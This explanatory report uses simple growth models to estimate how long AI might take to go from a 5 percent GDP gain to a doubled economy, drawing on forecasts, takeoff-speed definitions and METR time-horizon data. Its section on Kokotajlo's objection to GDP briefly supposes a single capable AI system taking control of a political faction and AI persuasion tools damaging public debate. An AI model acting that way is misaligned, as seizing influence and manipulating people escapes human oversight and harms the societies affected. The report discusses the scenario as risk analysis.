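# How many years from AI's first few percent of GDP to a doubled economy: simple growth models and their assumptions

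## The question and the growth arithmetic it needs

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all the finished goods and services a country produces in a year, and its growth is the usual measure of how fast an economy expands. Artificial intelligence (AI) can add to GDP by helping people produce more or by doing work in their place. Most forecasts estimate how much AI will add by some date. In his November 2025 post *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics*, on the blog Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak instead asked how many years would pass between the point where AI contributes 5 percent to GDP and the point where it has doubled GDP. In this report, "the interval" means that number of years.

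Barak left the date out because he was unsure how good AI is today, though somewhat surer how fast it is improving. He measured progress by the time horizon, defined by the research organisation METR as the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI model completes half the time. METR had found that the horizon doubled about every seven months, perhaps faster of late. Barak rounded this to six months, so that the horizon quadruples every year. The length of the horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. GPT-5, an OpenAI model of 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate, but only 26 minutes at 80%. Test tasks are also tidier than real ones, and Barak calls the resulting loss of performance the "messiness tax". He suspects that it reduces the horizon by a constant fraction.

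A constant fraction drops out of the answer. Suppose that AI's contribution reaches 5 percent of GDP when the horizon reaches some length A, and that AI has doubled GDP when the horizon reaches a longer length B. If the horizon today is H and grows by a factor r each year, it reaches A after log(A/H) / log(r) years and B after log(B/H) / log(r) years. Subtract one from the other:

interval = log(B/A) / log(r)

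H cancels out of the interval between the two points. When r is 4, a messiness tax that leaves models with a sixteenth of their test horizon delays both points by two years but doesn't change the interval. The slope r does not cancel, so if the horizon doubled each year instead of quadrupling, the interval would be twice as long.

The argument is sound as algebra, but it assumes the handicap is the same at both ends. If models lose a larger fraction on longer tasks, the handicap also reduces the slope. Barak concedes that this is open, since field experiments are few and their results mixed. AI could plausibly add 5 percent to GDP from office work alone, but doubling GDP probably requires a lot of physical work, such as construction, transport and care, and nobody knows whether the same trend holds there. If the handicap applies mainly at the second point, the interval is longer.

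Barak describes himself as "pretty out of my depth" on the economics. He sketches several rough models, none of which quite estimates the interval he asked about. The shortest result is about two years, for AI to go from half of an industry's tasks to 97 percent. The longest is one or two decades, for a tenfold rise in productivity.

### Doubling times, levels and rates

Real GDP is GDP adjusted for inflation, so a rise means more goods and services, not just higher prices. Because growth compounds, an economy growing at a constant yearly rate g doubles in ln(2) / ln(1 + g) years. For small rates, this is about 70 divided by the growth rate in percent.

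| Growth a year | Years to double | Output after ten years (start = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 122 |
| 3.5% | 20 | 141 |
| 7% | 10 | 197 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 1,379 |

Japan's economy grew by roughly 7 percent a year after the Second World War, when it was catching up with richer countries and could copy what they had already developed. Growth of 30 percent a year or more, called explosive growth, has no precedent in a large economy.

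Forecasts of AI's effect on growth are usually in percentage points. If AI adds 1.5 points to growth of 2 percent, the economy grows at 3.5 percent.

A technology can raise the level of output or the rate at which output grows. Suppose AI makes an economy 18 percent more productive over ten years and then has no further effect. Growth speeds up for a decade and then returns to its old pace, and GDP stays about 18 percent above the path it would have followed. If AI also permanently adds a percentage point to the growth rate, the gap keeps widening. With both effects, output nearly doubles in twenty years. These numbers come from a 2023 scenario by the economists Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek, which Cunningham (2025) summarises alongside more than a dozen others in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*.

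That falls well short of Barak's end point, though it sounds the same. Ordinary growth alone would raise output by about a third over the same twenty years, so AI leaves GDP only about 45 percent higher than it would have been without AI. This percentage is the level gain. On the most natural reading, Barak's two points are level gains of 5 and 100 percent, though his wording allows other interpretations.

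### Capital, labour and automation

Output comes from labour and capital (machines, buildings, software), but it can grow faster than either. Goldman Sachs's *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* defines total factor productivity (TFP) as real output divided by the combination of labour and capital inputs. If a country uses 1 percent more of each and gets 3 percent more output, its TFP has risen by about 2 percent. Labour productivity, a cruder measure, is output per worker or per hour. It rises whenever workers get more equipment, even if nobody has found a better way to work.

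The most useful definition of automation comes from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024) treats production as a series of tasks, each done by either labour or capital. Automation happens when machines take over a task from people. Acemoglu distinguishes this from other ways AI might raise output: helping workers with tasks they keep, improving machines at tasks they already do, or creating new tasks.

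### A century and a half at 2 percent

Machines have been taking over tasks for some two hundred years, from textile looms and steam engines onward, so there is a long record to consult. The Stanford economist Charles Jones has spent much of his career on it. As Jones (2025), in *AI and Economic Growth*, told an audience at the San Francisco Fed, American income per person has grown at about 2 percent a year for 150 years and has never strayed far from that line for long. In 1870 the country barely used electricity. Antibiotics, semiconductors, computers and the internet all came later, and none of them bent the line. (Total GDP has grown faster because the population has grown too: MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* puts the average since 1947 at about 3 percent.)

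In a later essay, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones notes that many of these technologies also automated part of research, through better instruments and equipment (quoted by the blog Conversable Economist in *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least*, 2026). So the hope that AI will speed up growth by speeding up discovery also has precedents, and they did not change the long-run growth rate either.

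One explanation is that sectors that improve slowly hold back the whole economy. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Growth depends less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve. A desktop computer has about 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive, because someone still has to decide what to compute. According to Jones, the share of American GDP spent on computers rose from about 2.5 to 3.1 percent in the 1990s and has since fallen to around 2 percent. Computer prices fell faster than computer use grew, so each further improvement affects a smaller share of the economy.

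The other explanation is that ideas get harder to find. An economy that had only the steam engine would have run into diminishing returns long ago. It took electricity, and later the computer, to keep growth at 2 percent, and AI may be the next technology to do so.

If so, AI's effect would be hard to see in growth figures. Suppose growth without AI would slip to 1 percent, and AI holds it at 2. GDP would be over 5 percent higher than it would have been without AI after about five years, and 100 percent higher after about seventy, but published growth would stay at its usual 2 percent throughout. Jones regards this as the pessimistic case. He finds it more persuasive that AI will change things profoundly, though over 25 years and not necessarily five.

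### What forecasters expect AI to add

Barak compares this record with two forecasts, about 0.1 point a year from Acemoglu and about 1.5 points from Goldman Sachs. Both figures are genuine, but they measure different things.

Acemoglu multiplies the share of tasks in which AI would be used by the average cost saving. AI could affect about 20 percent of American labour tasks, weighted by wages, and using it would be profitable within ten years for 23 percent of those, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. From experiments with early chatbots, he estimates that AI saves an average of 27 percent of labour costs, or 14.4 percent of total costs once capital's share is included. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives a 0.66 percent rise in TFP over the decade. GDP rises somewhat more, by 0.93 to 1.16 percent, because higher productivity draws in investment. Spread over ten years, that GDP gain is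 Barak's 0.1 point a year.

Two of the inputs to this multiplication look dated. The savings come from tools of 2022 and 2023, and Acemoglu leaves out any effect of AI on science because he thinks it is unlikely to be large within ten years. His estimates have barely changed since. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, gives them in June 2026 as about 0.55 percent for TFP and 1 to 1.5 percent for GDP. *AI Economics* (2026) compares his work with an estimate that the AI company Anthropic made in January 2026 from people's actual use of its model Claude. The two cover nearly the same share of wages, 18 to 20 percent. But Anthropic observed people finishing tasks 9 to 12 times faster, while the experiments Acemoglu used gave 1.2 to 1.6 times, and it made no deduction for tasks where AI would be unprofitable. Its first result was 1.8 points a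 year, which an adjustment cut to between 0.7 and 1.2. Even the lower end is several times Acemoglu's figure. Anthropic's data may overstate the speedup, though, since people bring to a chatbot the tasks it handles well.

Goldman Sachs's 1.5 points apply to labour productivity growth, and only during a ten-year period of widespread adoption. The bank assumes that AI will eventually automate 25 percent of work tasks, over five times Acemoglu's share, and *Goldman sees significant economic upside from AI adoption* adds that the two disagree about how easily displaced workers find other work. The bank expects AI to add far less to GDP growth. Advisor Perspectives' *Goldman Lifts US, Global Long-Term Growth Forecasts on AI Boost* (2023) reports an extra 0.1 point in 2027, rising to 0.4 in 2034. Goldman Sachs says the GDP figure is lower because its growth forecasts already allow for new technology,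 so adding the whole 1.5 points would count some of it twice, and because underlying productivity growth has been slowing.

Neither forecast contains the kind of interval Barak asked about. In Acemoglu's forecast, AI does not reach 5 percent of GDP within the decade. In Goldman Sachs's more generous forecast, AI passes 5 percent a little over three years into the boom, but the boom ends with output about 15 percent higher, so the gain never reaches the 100 percent needed to double the economy.

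The data from 2025 and 2026 have not settled which forecast is closer. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* reports Brynjolfsson's estimate that American productivity grew about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double its ten-year average, and he credits AI with part of that. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas also came to see first signs of AI in the aggregate figures in March 2026. But The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* notes that output has outgrown employment by at least two points in nearly a third of years since 1950, so one such year proves little.

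Spending on AI also makes the figures harder to interpret, because building data centres adds to GDP whether or not anyone's work gets more productive. Even this effect was small in the United States in 2025 because much of the equipment came from Taiwan and Korea, as Goldman Sachs's chief economist Jan Hatzius explained in Tom's Guide's *AI contributed 'basically zero' to the US economy last year*. The bank expects AI investment to add as much as 0.6 percentage points to American growth in 2027, with productivity gains still limited, according to Business Today's *Global economy to grow 2.8% in 2027*.

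The estimates at the high end of the range are far above normal growth rates. Korinek and Donghyun Suh get growth of about 18 percent a year if machines can do all work within twenty years. GATE, a model that Ege Erdil and colleagues built at the research group Epoch AI, gives 30 percent a year for the world economy by 2035 on its default settings. Cunningham lists this as growth on top of the normal rate, but the passages he quotes describe total growth. He also quotes Erdil, the lead author, who does not personally expect 30 percent growth in the United States over the next ten years and points to uncertainty about the model.

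The estimates range from under a tenth of a percentage point to 30 percent, a several-hundredfold gap that better data on today's AI would not close. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap to "weak links", tasks that stay slow or scarce and so limit output however cheap everything else becomes. He cites a paper by Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which output is 4 percent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that for very large gains "we really, really need something close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence), and he doubts that AGI is close.

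## What "5 percent" and "doubling" can mean

Barak uses "5 percent" in two senses. His example on Windows on Theory starts when AI contributes "a 5% total growth in GDP", which sounds like a gain in the level of GDP. A few paragraphs later, he says that AI would have to supply around 5 percent of extra growth a year for GDP to double in a decade, which is a yearly rate. His end point also shifts, from a growth rate to a level. He introduces the question as the time from "significant growth to explosive growth", then illustrates it with a doubling of GDP.

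So two people could agree entirely on how fast AI is improving and still give different intervals, because they have different points in mind.

### Starting points and end points

At least four situations fit the words "AI contributes 5 percent":

- GDP is 5 percent higher than it would have been without AI.
- AI adds 5 percentage points to a year's growth, so an economy that would have grown by 2 percent grows by 7.
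- AI accounts for 5 percent of growth. If growth is 2 percent, AI's part is 0.1 percentage points.
- Sales of AI products and services equal 5 percent of GDP.

In a $30 trillion economy, a level gain of 5 percent is $1.5 trillion of extra output a year, while 5 percent of growth, or 0.1 points, is $30 billion. Acemoglu forecasts that AI will add about 0.1 points a year. That would reach the "5 percent of growth" mark immediately, though output would be only about 1 percent higher after ten years.

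AI sales are harder to relate to GDP because they measure what customers pay, which can be more or less than what the economy gains. If a company buys an AI service and drops an older software subscription, AI sales rise but output may not change. Output rises by much more than the sale if the service lets the company's staff do twice the work for a small fee.

A "doubled" economy can mean at least three things. GDP could be twice what it would have been without AI. Growth could become explosive, reaching 30 percent a year. Or GDP could double within a single year.

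Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, describes 30 percent annual growth as ten years of ordinary progress squeezed into each year. Britain and America took from 1880 to 1950 to bring electricity to their factories and homes. At ten times the speed, that would have taken seven years. The first commercial mobile phone, in 1983, cost about $10,000 and needed ten hours of charging for half an hour of talk. At the same speed, going from that phone to billions of smartphones would have taken about four years.

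Tom Davidson's later *Takeoff speeds report* instead measures the time it takes world GDP growth to rise from 5 percent to 20 percent a year. He chose 5 percent because it is well above the recent rate of 3 percent, and 20 percent because he expects people would struggle to keep up with events at that speed. He excludes growth from recovery after a war or disaster. He also suggests an alternative starting point, when AI adds about $5 trillion a year to world GDP. World output is somewhat over $100 trillion, so this is close to a 5 percent gain in the level of GDP. He admits that all such start and end points are fairly arbitrary.

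Level gains fit Barak's question best, but measuring them requires economists to estimate how large the economy would have been without AI, which nobody can observe. Ordinary uncertainty about growth could easily hide a 5 percent gap that opens over several years, but not a 100 percent gap. Growth rates and doublings of total output appear directly in the statistics. On attribution, Davidson argues that if growth speeds up sharply and no other cause is apparent, it is reasonable to credit AI with most of the speedup.

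### The simplest rule

Suppose the level gain starts at 5 percent and multiplies by a constant factor r each year. After t years it is 5 × r^t percent. It reaches 100 percent when r^t = 20, so

interval = ln(20) / ln(r)

This is the formula from the previous section with B/A set to 20, except that r now describes AI's contribution to GDP rather than the time horizon.

| Annual growth factor (r) | Years from a 5% to a 100% level gain |
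|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 1.3 |

With r = 2, for example, the gain goes from 5 percent to 10, 20, 40 and 80, and passes 100 early in the fifth year. The interval is most sensitive to r when r is small. Raising r from 1.5 to 2 shortens it by three years, while raising r from 4 to 10 shortens it by less than one.

The rule's weak point is the choice of r. Barak's factor of 4 comes from the time horizon, and it does not follow from METR's data that GDP gains quadruple whenever the horizon does. The value of r depends on how fast the number and quality of AI systems grow if they work like additional employees, or on which tasks remain if they take over tasks one by one.

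The value of r can also change from year to year. If the gain quadruples in the first year, from 5 to 20 percent, and then doubles each year, the interval is 3.3 years instead of 2.2. The gain might not multiply at all. Suppose AI adds a steady 5 points to growth, so GDP grows by 7 percent a year instead of 2. The level gain passes 5 percent after about a year and 100 percent after about fourteen and a half. That interval of 13.5 years is nearly twice as long as in the slowest row of the table, even though the economy grows as fast as post-war Japan's.

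### The same path under different definitions

The figures below are this report's own calculations. They all assume that the level gain quadruples every year, and they differ only in how "5 percent" and "doubling" are defined. Growth means growth over the preceding year. For simplicity, the calculations leave out ordinary growth of 2 percent, which would change each result by less than a tenth of a year.

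| Starting point | To a doubled level | To 30% growth | To a one-year doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level gain of 5% | 2.2 years | 1.6 years | 2.7 years |
| AI adds 5 points to growth | 1.9 years | 1.4 years | 2.4 years |
| AI adds 0.1 point to growth | 4.8 years | 4.2 years | 5.3 years |

These numbers come from converting each growth rate into a level gain. If the gain is now G, it was G/4 a year ago, so GDP has grown over the year by a factor of (1 + G) / (1 + G/4). Setting this factor to 1.05 gives G = 6.8 percent. The path reaches that slightly later than a 5 percent gain, so the interval in the second row is a little shorter. Setting the factor to 1.001 gives G = 0.13 percent, so the interval starts more than two and a half years earlier. Growth of 30 percent corresponds to a level gain of 44 percent, and a one-year doubling to a gain of 200 percent.

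The longest interval in the table is almost four times the shortest, even though AI's effect on the economy is the same in every cell. Most of that spread comes from the 0.1-point start. People who start counting when AI first shows up in the growth figures will expect a much longer interval than people who start at a 5 percent gain.

AI sales are not in the table because the time from a given level of sales to doubling depends on the ratio of GDP gains to sales. If the gain is always twice the value of sales, sales of 5 percent of GDP correspond to a level gain of 10 percent, and a doubled level is 1.7 years away. If the gain is always half the value of sales, a doubled level is 2.7 years away.

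On slower paths, the end points can come in a different order. If we again ignore ordinary growth and the level gain multiplies by r each year, yearly growth can approach r − 1 but never exceed it. With r = 1.5, growth levels off near 50 percent, so GDP never doubles in a year. The level gain reaches 100 percent after 7.4 years, but growth doesn't reach 30 percent until 9.4 years. Explosive growth comes before the 100 percent level gain only if r is above about 1.9.

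From here on, the interval runs from a 5 percent to a 100 percent level gain, unless a source uses other points.

### Christiano's doubling test

AI risk researchers had argued for years about a similar question under the name "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from having a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. AI Impacts, a research group, recounts that the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs as slow if they take decades or centuries, moderate if they take months or years, and fast if they take minutes to days. But there was no agreement on what marks the start and end of a takeoff, so nobody could check which label applied.

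Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test that needs only figures for world output. He calls a takeoff slow if output completes a doubling over some four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling. The idea is that the world would see several years of large effects from AI before enormous ones. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would be far faster than the world economy has ever grown.

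In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson restates the test as a ratio between successive doubling times. If output doubles in eight years and then again in two, the ratio is 4. Davidson calls ratios of 4 or more fast and ratios of 2 or less slow, and he says Christiano's best guess in 2017 was about 2. He calculated past ratios from the economist David Roodman's estimates of world output. The doubling time fell from about 223 years up to 1820 to 83 years by 1870 and 33 by 1913, which gives ratios between 2 and 3. Every ratio since 1913 has been below 2. A ratio above 4 may have occurred around the start of farming, but the data for that period are very rough. Davidson's own best guess for AI is that a couple of ratios will be 3 or 4 before they settle slightly below 2. He also thinks it plausible (more than 20 percent likely) that one will exceed 8.

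The post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that GDP could appear to jump even if AI improves gradually for many years. If the part of the economy that AI produces grows quickly from a tiny base, it stays too small to notice in GDP until shortly before it overtakes the rest.

Christiano replied with a simple case in which AI can fully replace people, so total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. If human output is 1, the first one-year doubling comes when AI output rises from 1 to 3, which takes the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that year began, AI output was 1/81, so the total rose from 1.01 to 2 over those four years. That is just short of a doubling, but ordinary growth in human output makes up the difference, so the takeoff only just counts as slow.

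The ln(20) / ln(r) rule applies directly to this case, since the level gain is AI output divided by human output. Tripling means r = 3 and an interval of 2.7 years. With r = 4, GDP is 50 percent above its no-AI level when the first one-year doubling begins, and four years earlier AI contributed almost nothing, so no four-year doubling comes first. If the gain multiplies at a constant rate, then, intervals shorter than about 2.7 years correspond to a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense and longer ones to a slow takeoff.

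At the time of the exchange, Christiano thought the value of AI's output was more than tripling each year, which on its own would point to a fast takeoff. He expected several things to slow the takeoff down. People and AI produce more together than they would separately, so AI has sizeable effects on output earlier than the simple case implies. AI progress also depends on computers and large experiments, which grow more slowly than the supply of AI labour. Investment can't keep multiplying once it reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. However, AI companies might put much of their AI labour into improving AI, so that progress accelerates while AI's share of the wider economy is still small.

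After weighing these, he raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30 percent to between 40 and 50 percent. Nearly all of that was for scenarios close to the boundary, and he gave less than 10 percent to a sudden leap. One commenter, unlike him, considered the extra output from combining people and AI small enough to ignore, which would make a fast takeoff more likely.

Christiano was most uncertain about how much revenue AI would earn before it transformed the economy. He guessed that this revenue was then in the billions of dollars and growing two- to fourfold a year. If it reached tens of trillions before the transformation, he thought a slow takeoff very likely. If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, whether the takeoff counted as slow would depend heavily on how one valued investments in future AI. The post's author partly agreed, accepting that an AI sector doubling every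 year from a few billion dollars could produce a plausible takeoff that passes the test.

Forecasters haven't settled the matter either. The first 221 people to answer Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (2018) put the chance of a slow takeoff, which requires a four-year doubling, at 57 percent. Another Metaculus question, *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles before 2050?* (WilliamKiely 2020), stood at 43 percent. The 57 percent looks too high by comparison, unless many forecasters answering the older question assumed that a very fast doubling would happen eventually, or were looking beyond 2050. The 57 percent is weak evidence about how quickly AI's effects will arrive.

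### Prices, new products and real GDP

All of these definitions rely on GDP, which can be a poor guide to technological change. The simplest complication is inflation, which nominal GDP includes and real GDP leaves out. According to Macmillan's textbook page *Nominal vs. Real GDP*, American GDP rose by 63 percent between 2000 and 2013 in nominal terms but only 21.7 percent in real terms. At those rates, the economy would double in about 18 years in nominal terms and about 46 in real terms. Barak's doubling only makes sense in real terms. AI sales as a share of GDP is a ratio of nominal amounts, which is another reason not to infer a GDP gain directly from it.

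Real GDP growth is the average growth in the quantity of each product, weighted by the product's share of spending. If people spend 2 percent of their money on a service and its quantity rises by 10 percent, real GDP rises by 0.2 percent. If the price then falls so far that the service takes only 1 percent of spending, the next 10 percent rise adds 0.1 percent. The products that improve most can therefore end up with the least weight in real GDP growth, as happened with computers.

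In *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, John Wentworth argues from this that real GDP mostly tracks the goods that technology has not revolutionised. If you value 1960 output at recent prices, expensive things such as property dominate the total, and goods that have since become cheap count for little, however much they mattered at the time. The argument is strongest for calculations that use one recent year's prices throughout. Statistical agencies that update the weights regularly count a product's growth for more while people still spend a lot on it. But the weight still shrinks when spending on the product falls, and AI prices are falling quickly.

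Quality improvements and new products make GDP harder to measure. Davidson explains that GDP is supposed to count better phones as well as more phones, so statisticians have to judge how much of a price difference reflects an improvement. A new product has no earlier price to compare. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, notes that the problem is worst when a product is free, as software often is. One remedy, used by the GDP-B project, is to ask people how much money they would accept to give the product up. GDP also omits unpaid work at home, so it counts a restaurant meal in full but not the work of cooking the same meal at home. If AI lets people do for themselves what they used to pay a professional for, some output could disappear from GDP while people become better off.

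Philip Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, considers all of these fixable in principle. His deeper objection is that real GDP measures prosperity consistently only if everyone has the same tastes and divides their spending the same way whether rich or poor, which real people don't do. He imagines an economy that produces only food, with output growing by 5 percent a year, until somebody invents the string quartet. Performances grow by 1 percent a year. As people get their fill of food, they spend more of their money on music, and GDP growth falls from 5 percent towards 1. They are better off than they would have been without the invention, because they have just as much food and music as well, yet real GDP ends up lower.

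An AI boom could work in the same way if it produced a stream of new products that were scarce at first. In another of Trammell's examples, every product eventually becomes free and unlimited, but by then people have moved their spending to newer things, and GDP growth stays constant throughout. He compares this to old books, since anyone can open as many digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like, but people spend their money on new books. New products can also have the opposite effect. *Exponential GDP growth from linear growth in variety* shows that GDP can grow exponentially even if new products arrive only at a steady pace, provided each spreads quickly while it has a sizeable share of spending.

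Trammell thinks machines will probably end up doing everything people do, and that growth could then be millions of times faster than today. But he sees only about a 50 percent chance that real GDP growth will ever exceed ten times its current rate, which for the world economy is roughly the 30 percent threshold. If he is right, explosive growth is a risky end point to choose, because AI could transform production without GDP growth ever reaching that threshold.

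The objection is weaker for a short interval. Trammell accepts that GDP and prosperity move together within a country over short periods, but he doubts comparisons between possible futures twenty or more years ahead. Spending habits have less time to change in two or three years than in two or three decades, when they could change so much that the meaning of a doubled real GDP would be much less clear.

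### Could the decisive events come first?

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, objects to GDP for a different reason. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, he argues that the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce AI risk, matters most for that risk and could come years before world output speeds up. Advances in AI would cause both events, but each may require different abilities and involve different delays, and he sees no reason to expect the two to coincide.

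His examples rely largely on cost and time. Before AI can speed up the whole economy, it has to be cheaper than people in many jobs, and companies have to design products, build factories and displace established competitors. One very capable system might be enough to gain control of a political faction, even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. Rival governments might keep their best AI for themselves, so it never reaches the market. Or AI persuasion tools might damage public debate so badly that societies could no longer manage the risks.

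Kokotajlo also offers a historical parallel. Cortés conquered Mexico in only two years, and by 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but growth in world output didn't take off until around 1850.

One commenter disputed the history, citing Maddison Project data in which the United Kingdom's population grew 0.14 percent a year between 1000 and 1500, already fast by earlier standards, and 0.39 percent a year between 1500 and 1700. On these figures, growth was speeding up during the conquests, so an attentive observer would have had some warning. The commenter suggested that the modern equivalent would be American output doubling in 15 years and then again in 7, with events becoming plainly strange during the second doubling. Kokotajlo disputed some of the numbers, which are uncertain for such early periods, but conceded that the Industrial Revolution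 supported his case less than he had thought. He also agreed that GDP in the leading countries and the share prices of AI companies would be better signals than world GDP. The argument about costs and delays doesn't depend on the history and still stands.

Barak might agree, since he expects GDP to show AI's effect eventually if AI is as transformative as the Industrial Revolution, and Kokotajlo's point is about what may happen before then. Davidson accepts in the *Takeoff speeds report* that GDP lags behind AI's abilities and that dangerous abilities may appear long before the economic signs. He keeps GDP as one measure because it tends to go with military power, technological progress and a society's total capacity to produce. But too little physical equipment could hold GDP back, so an increase from 100 billion to a trillion human-level AI systems might raise it by much less than a factor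 of two. He therefore puts more weight on a measure of ability, the time from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them.

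## How fast AI's abilities, prices and sales are changing

So far we have assumed a value for the annual growth factor r. Researchers have measured how fast AI is changing, mainly in the length of the tasks it can complete, the price of using it and the revenue it earns. The rates range from a factor of about 3 a year to about 50. None of these studies measures AI's contribution to GDP, so using any of them to estimate the interval requires a further assumption.

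### How METR measures a time horizon

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times, an average that gives less weight to a few very slow attempts. AI models then attempt the same tasks, six times each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that each model is fitted with an S-shaped (logistic) curve that gives its chance of success at each task length. The chance is near 100 percent for very short tasks and falls as they get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

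A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. Models usually finish several times faster than a person. The chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so it isn't 50% on every two-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

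*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method and reported the seven-month doubling time that Barak started from. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the test from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the trend. A quantity that doubles every d days grows by a factor of 2^(365/d) per year.

| Models released | Doubling time | Annual growth factor |
|---|---|---|
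| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 |

Estimates from later in 2026 are less extreme than the bottom row. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) estimates that METR's time horizons at 80 percent success double every 4.2 months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives a doubling "roughly every four months". At these rates, time horizons grow by factors of about 7 and 8 a year, respectively.

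If the level gain in GDP grew as fast as the horizon, the interval would be 2.3 years using the top row and about one year using the bottom row.

### How far to trust the slope

The table suggests that progress has sped up, but the rates are less certain than its figures imply. METR's 95 percent range for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which means growth by a factor of 4.8 to 10.6 a year. METR gives no range for the trend since 2024, which is based on fewer models and a shorter period.

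The estimated growth rate also depends on the choice of tasks. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with METR's old task set and 131 days with its new one, although the two estimates cover mostly the same models. The new set made the trend line steeper because it lowered estimates for some early models and raised them for some later ones. METR's estimate fell by 57 percent for one version of GPT-4 and rose by 55 percent for GPT-5. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, so the two sets measure slightly different trends.

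AI time horizons may also have grown quickly since 2023 partly because the middle of METR's scale is easier to cross than the rest. METR's curve assumes that a task gets harder for AI by the same amount each time the length of time a human needs for it doubles. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and re-estimated the horizons of 26 models. He found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes but rises steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is then much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. On METR's figures, the best models crossed most of the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. If the easy range explains some of the growth since 2023, a forecast that continues that growth would be too steep.

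Errors in the human times seem to affect the slope less. METR treats each task's length as exactly known, even when few people attempted the task or nobody finished it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for this uncertainty and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less stable. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent, and a consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That matters little for the interval, which depends on the slope. One untested possibility is that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. The long tasks would then look shorter than they should, and the true trend would be steeper than the measured one.

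METR also corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting in March 2026, but this barely changed the trend, though it did change individual horizons. The writer Dror Poleg, who charts METR's published results with models up to April 2026, lists doubling times of about 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023.

### Horizons above 16 hours

METR needs both tasks that a model can do and tasks that it can't to locate the model's 50 percent point. By 2026 it was running out of tasks that models couldn't do. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

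METR's central estimate of the time horizon for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, but the range ran from 5 to 66 hours, as the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The top of that range would put the model far above the previous trend, while the bottom would make it no better than the model before it. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

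Forecasters have tried to get around this with measures such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks into a single number. Among the models METR has tested, about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the horizon at 80 percent success. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, which would mean the horizon grows sevenfold each year. This agrees with the four-month estimates but does not independently confirm them, because the five-point rule comes from METR's horizons.

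In November 2026 METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at work that calls for judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies train models heavily on work that a computer can check, such as code and mathematics, so a trend measured on such work may not hold in the rest of the economy.

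### Why Barak chose 4

Barak wrote before the January table appeared, when METR's figure of about three months for models after 2024 was much less certain. His factor of 4 is close to the trend since 2019 but well below every reading since 2023.

He had reasons not to just take the fastest number. AI companies have sustained the trend by increasing inputs such as computing power, staff and money. Epoch AI estimated that the computing power used to train models was doubling every six months, and each doubling is harder to pay for than the last. Progress would also slow if models had to learn from physical experiments, which take time, instead of from existing text. On the other hand, people divide long projects into pieces that fit a day, a week or a quarter. An AI model that can reliably do the pieces might be able to do the whole project, in which case the horizon would no longer be a useful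 limit.

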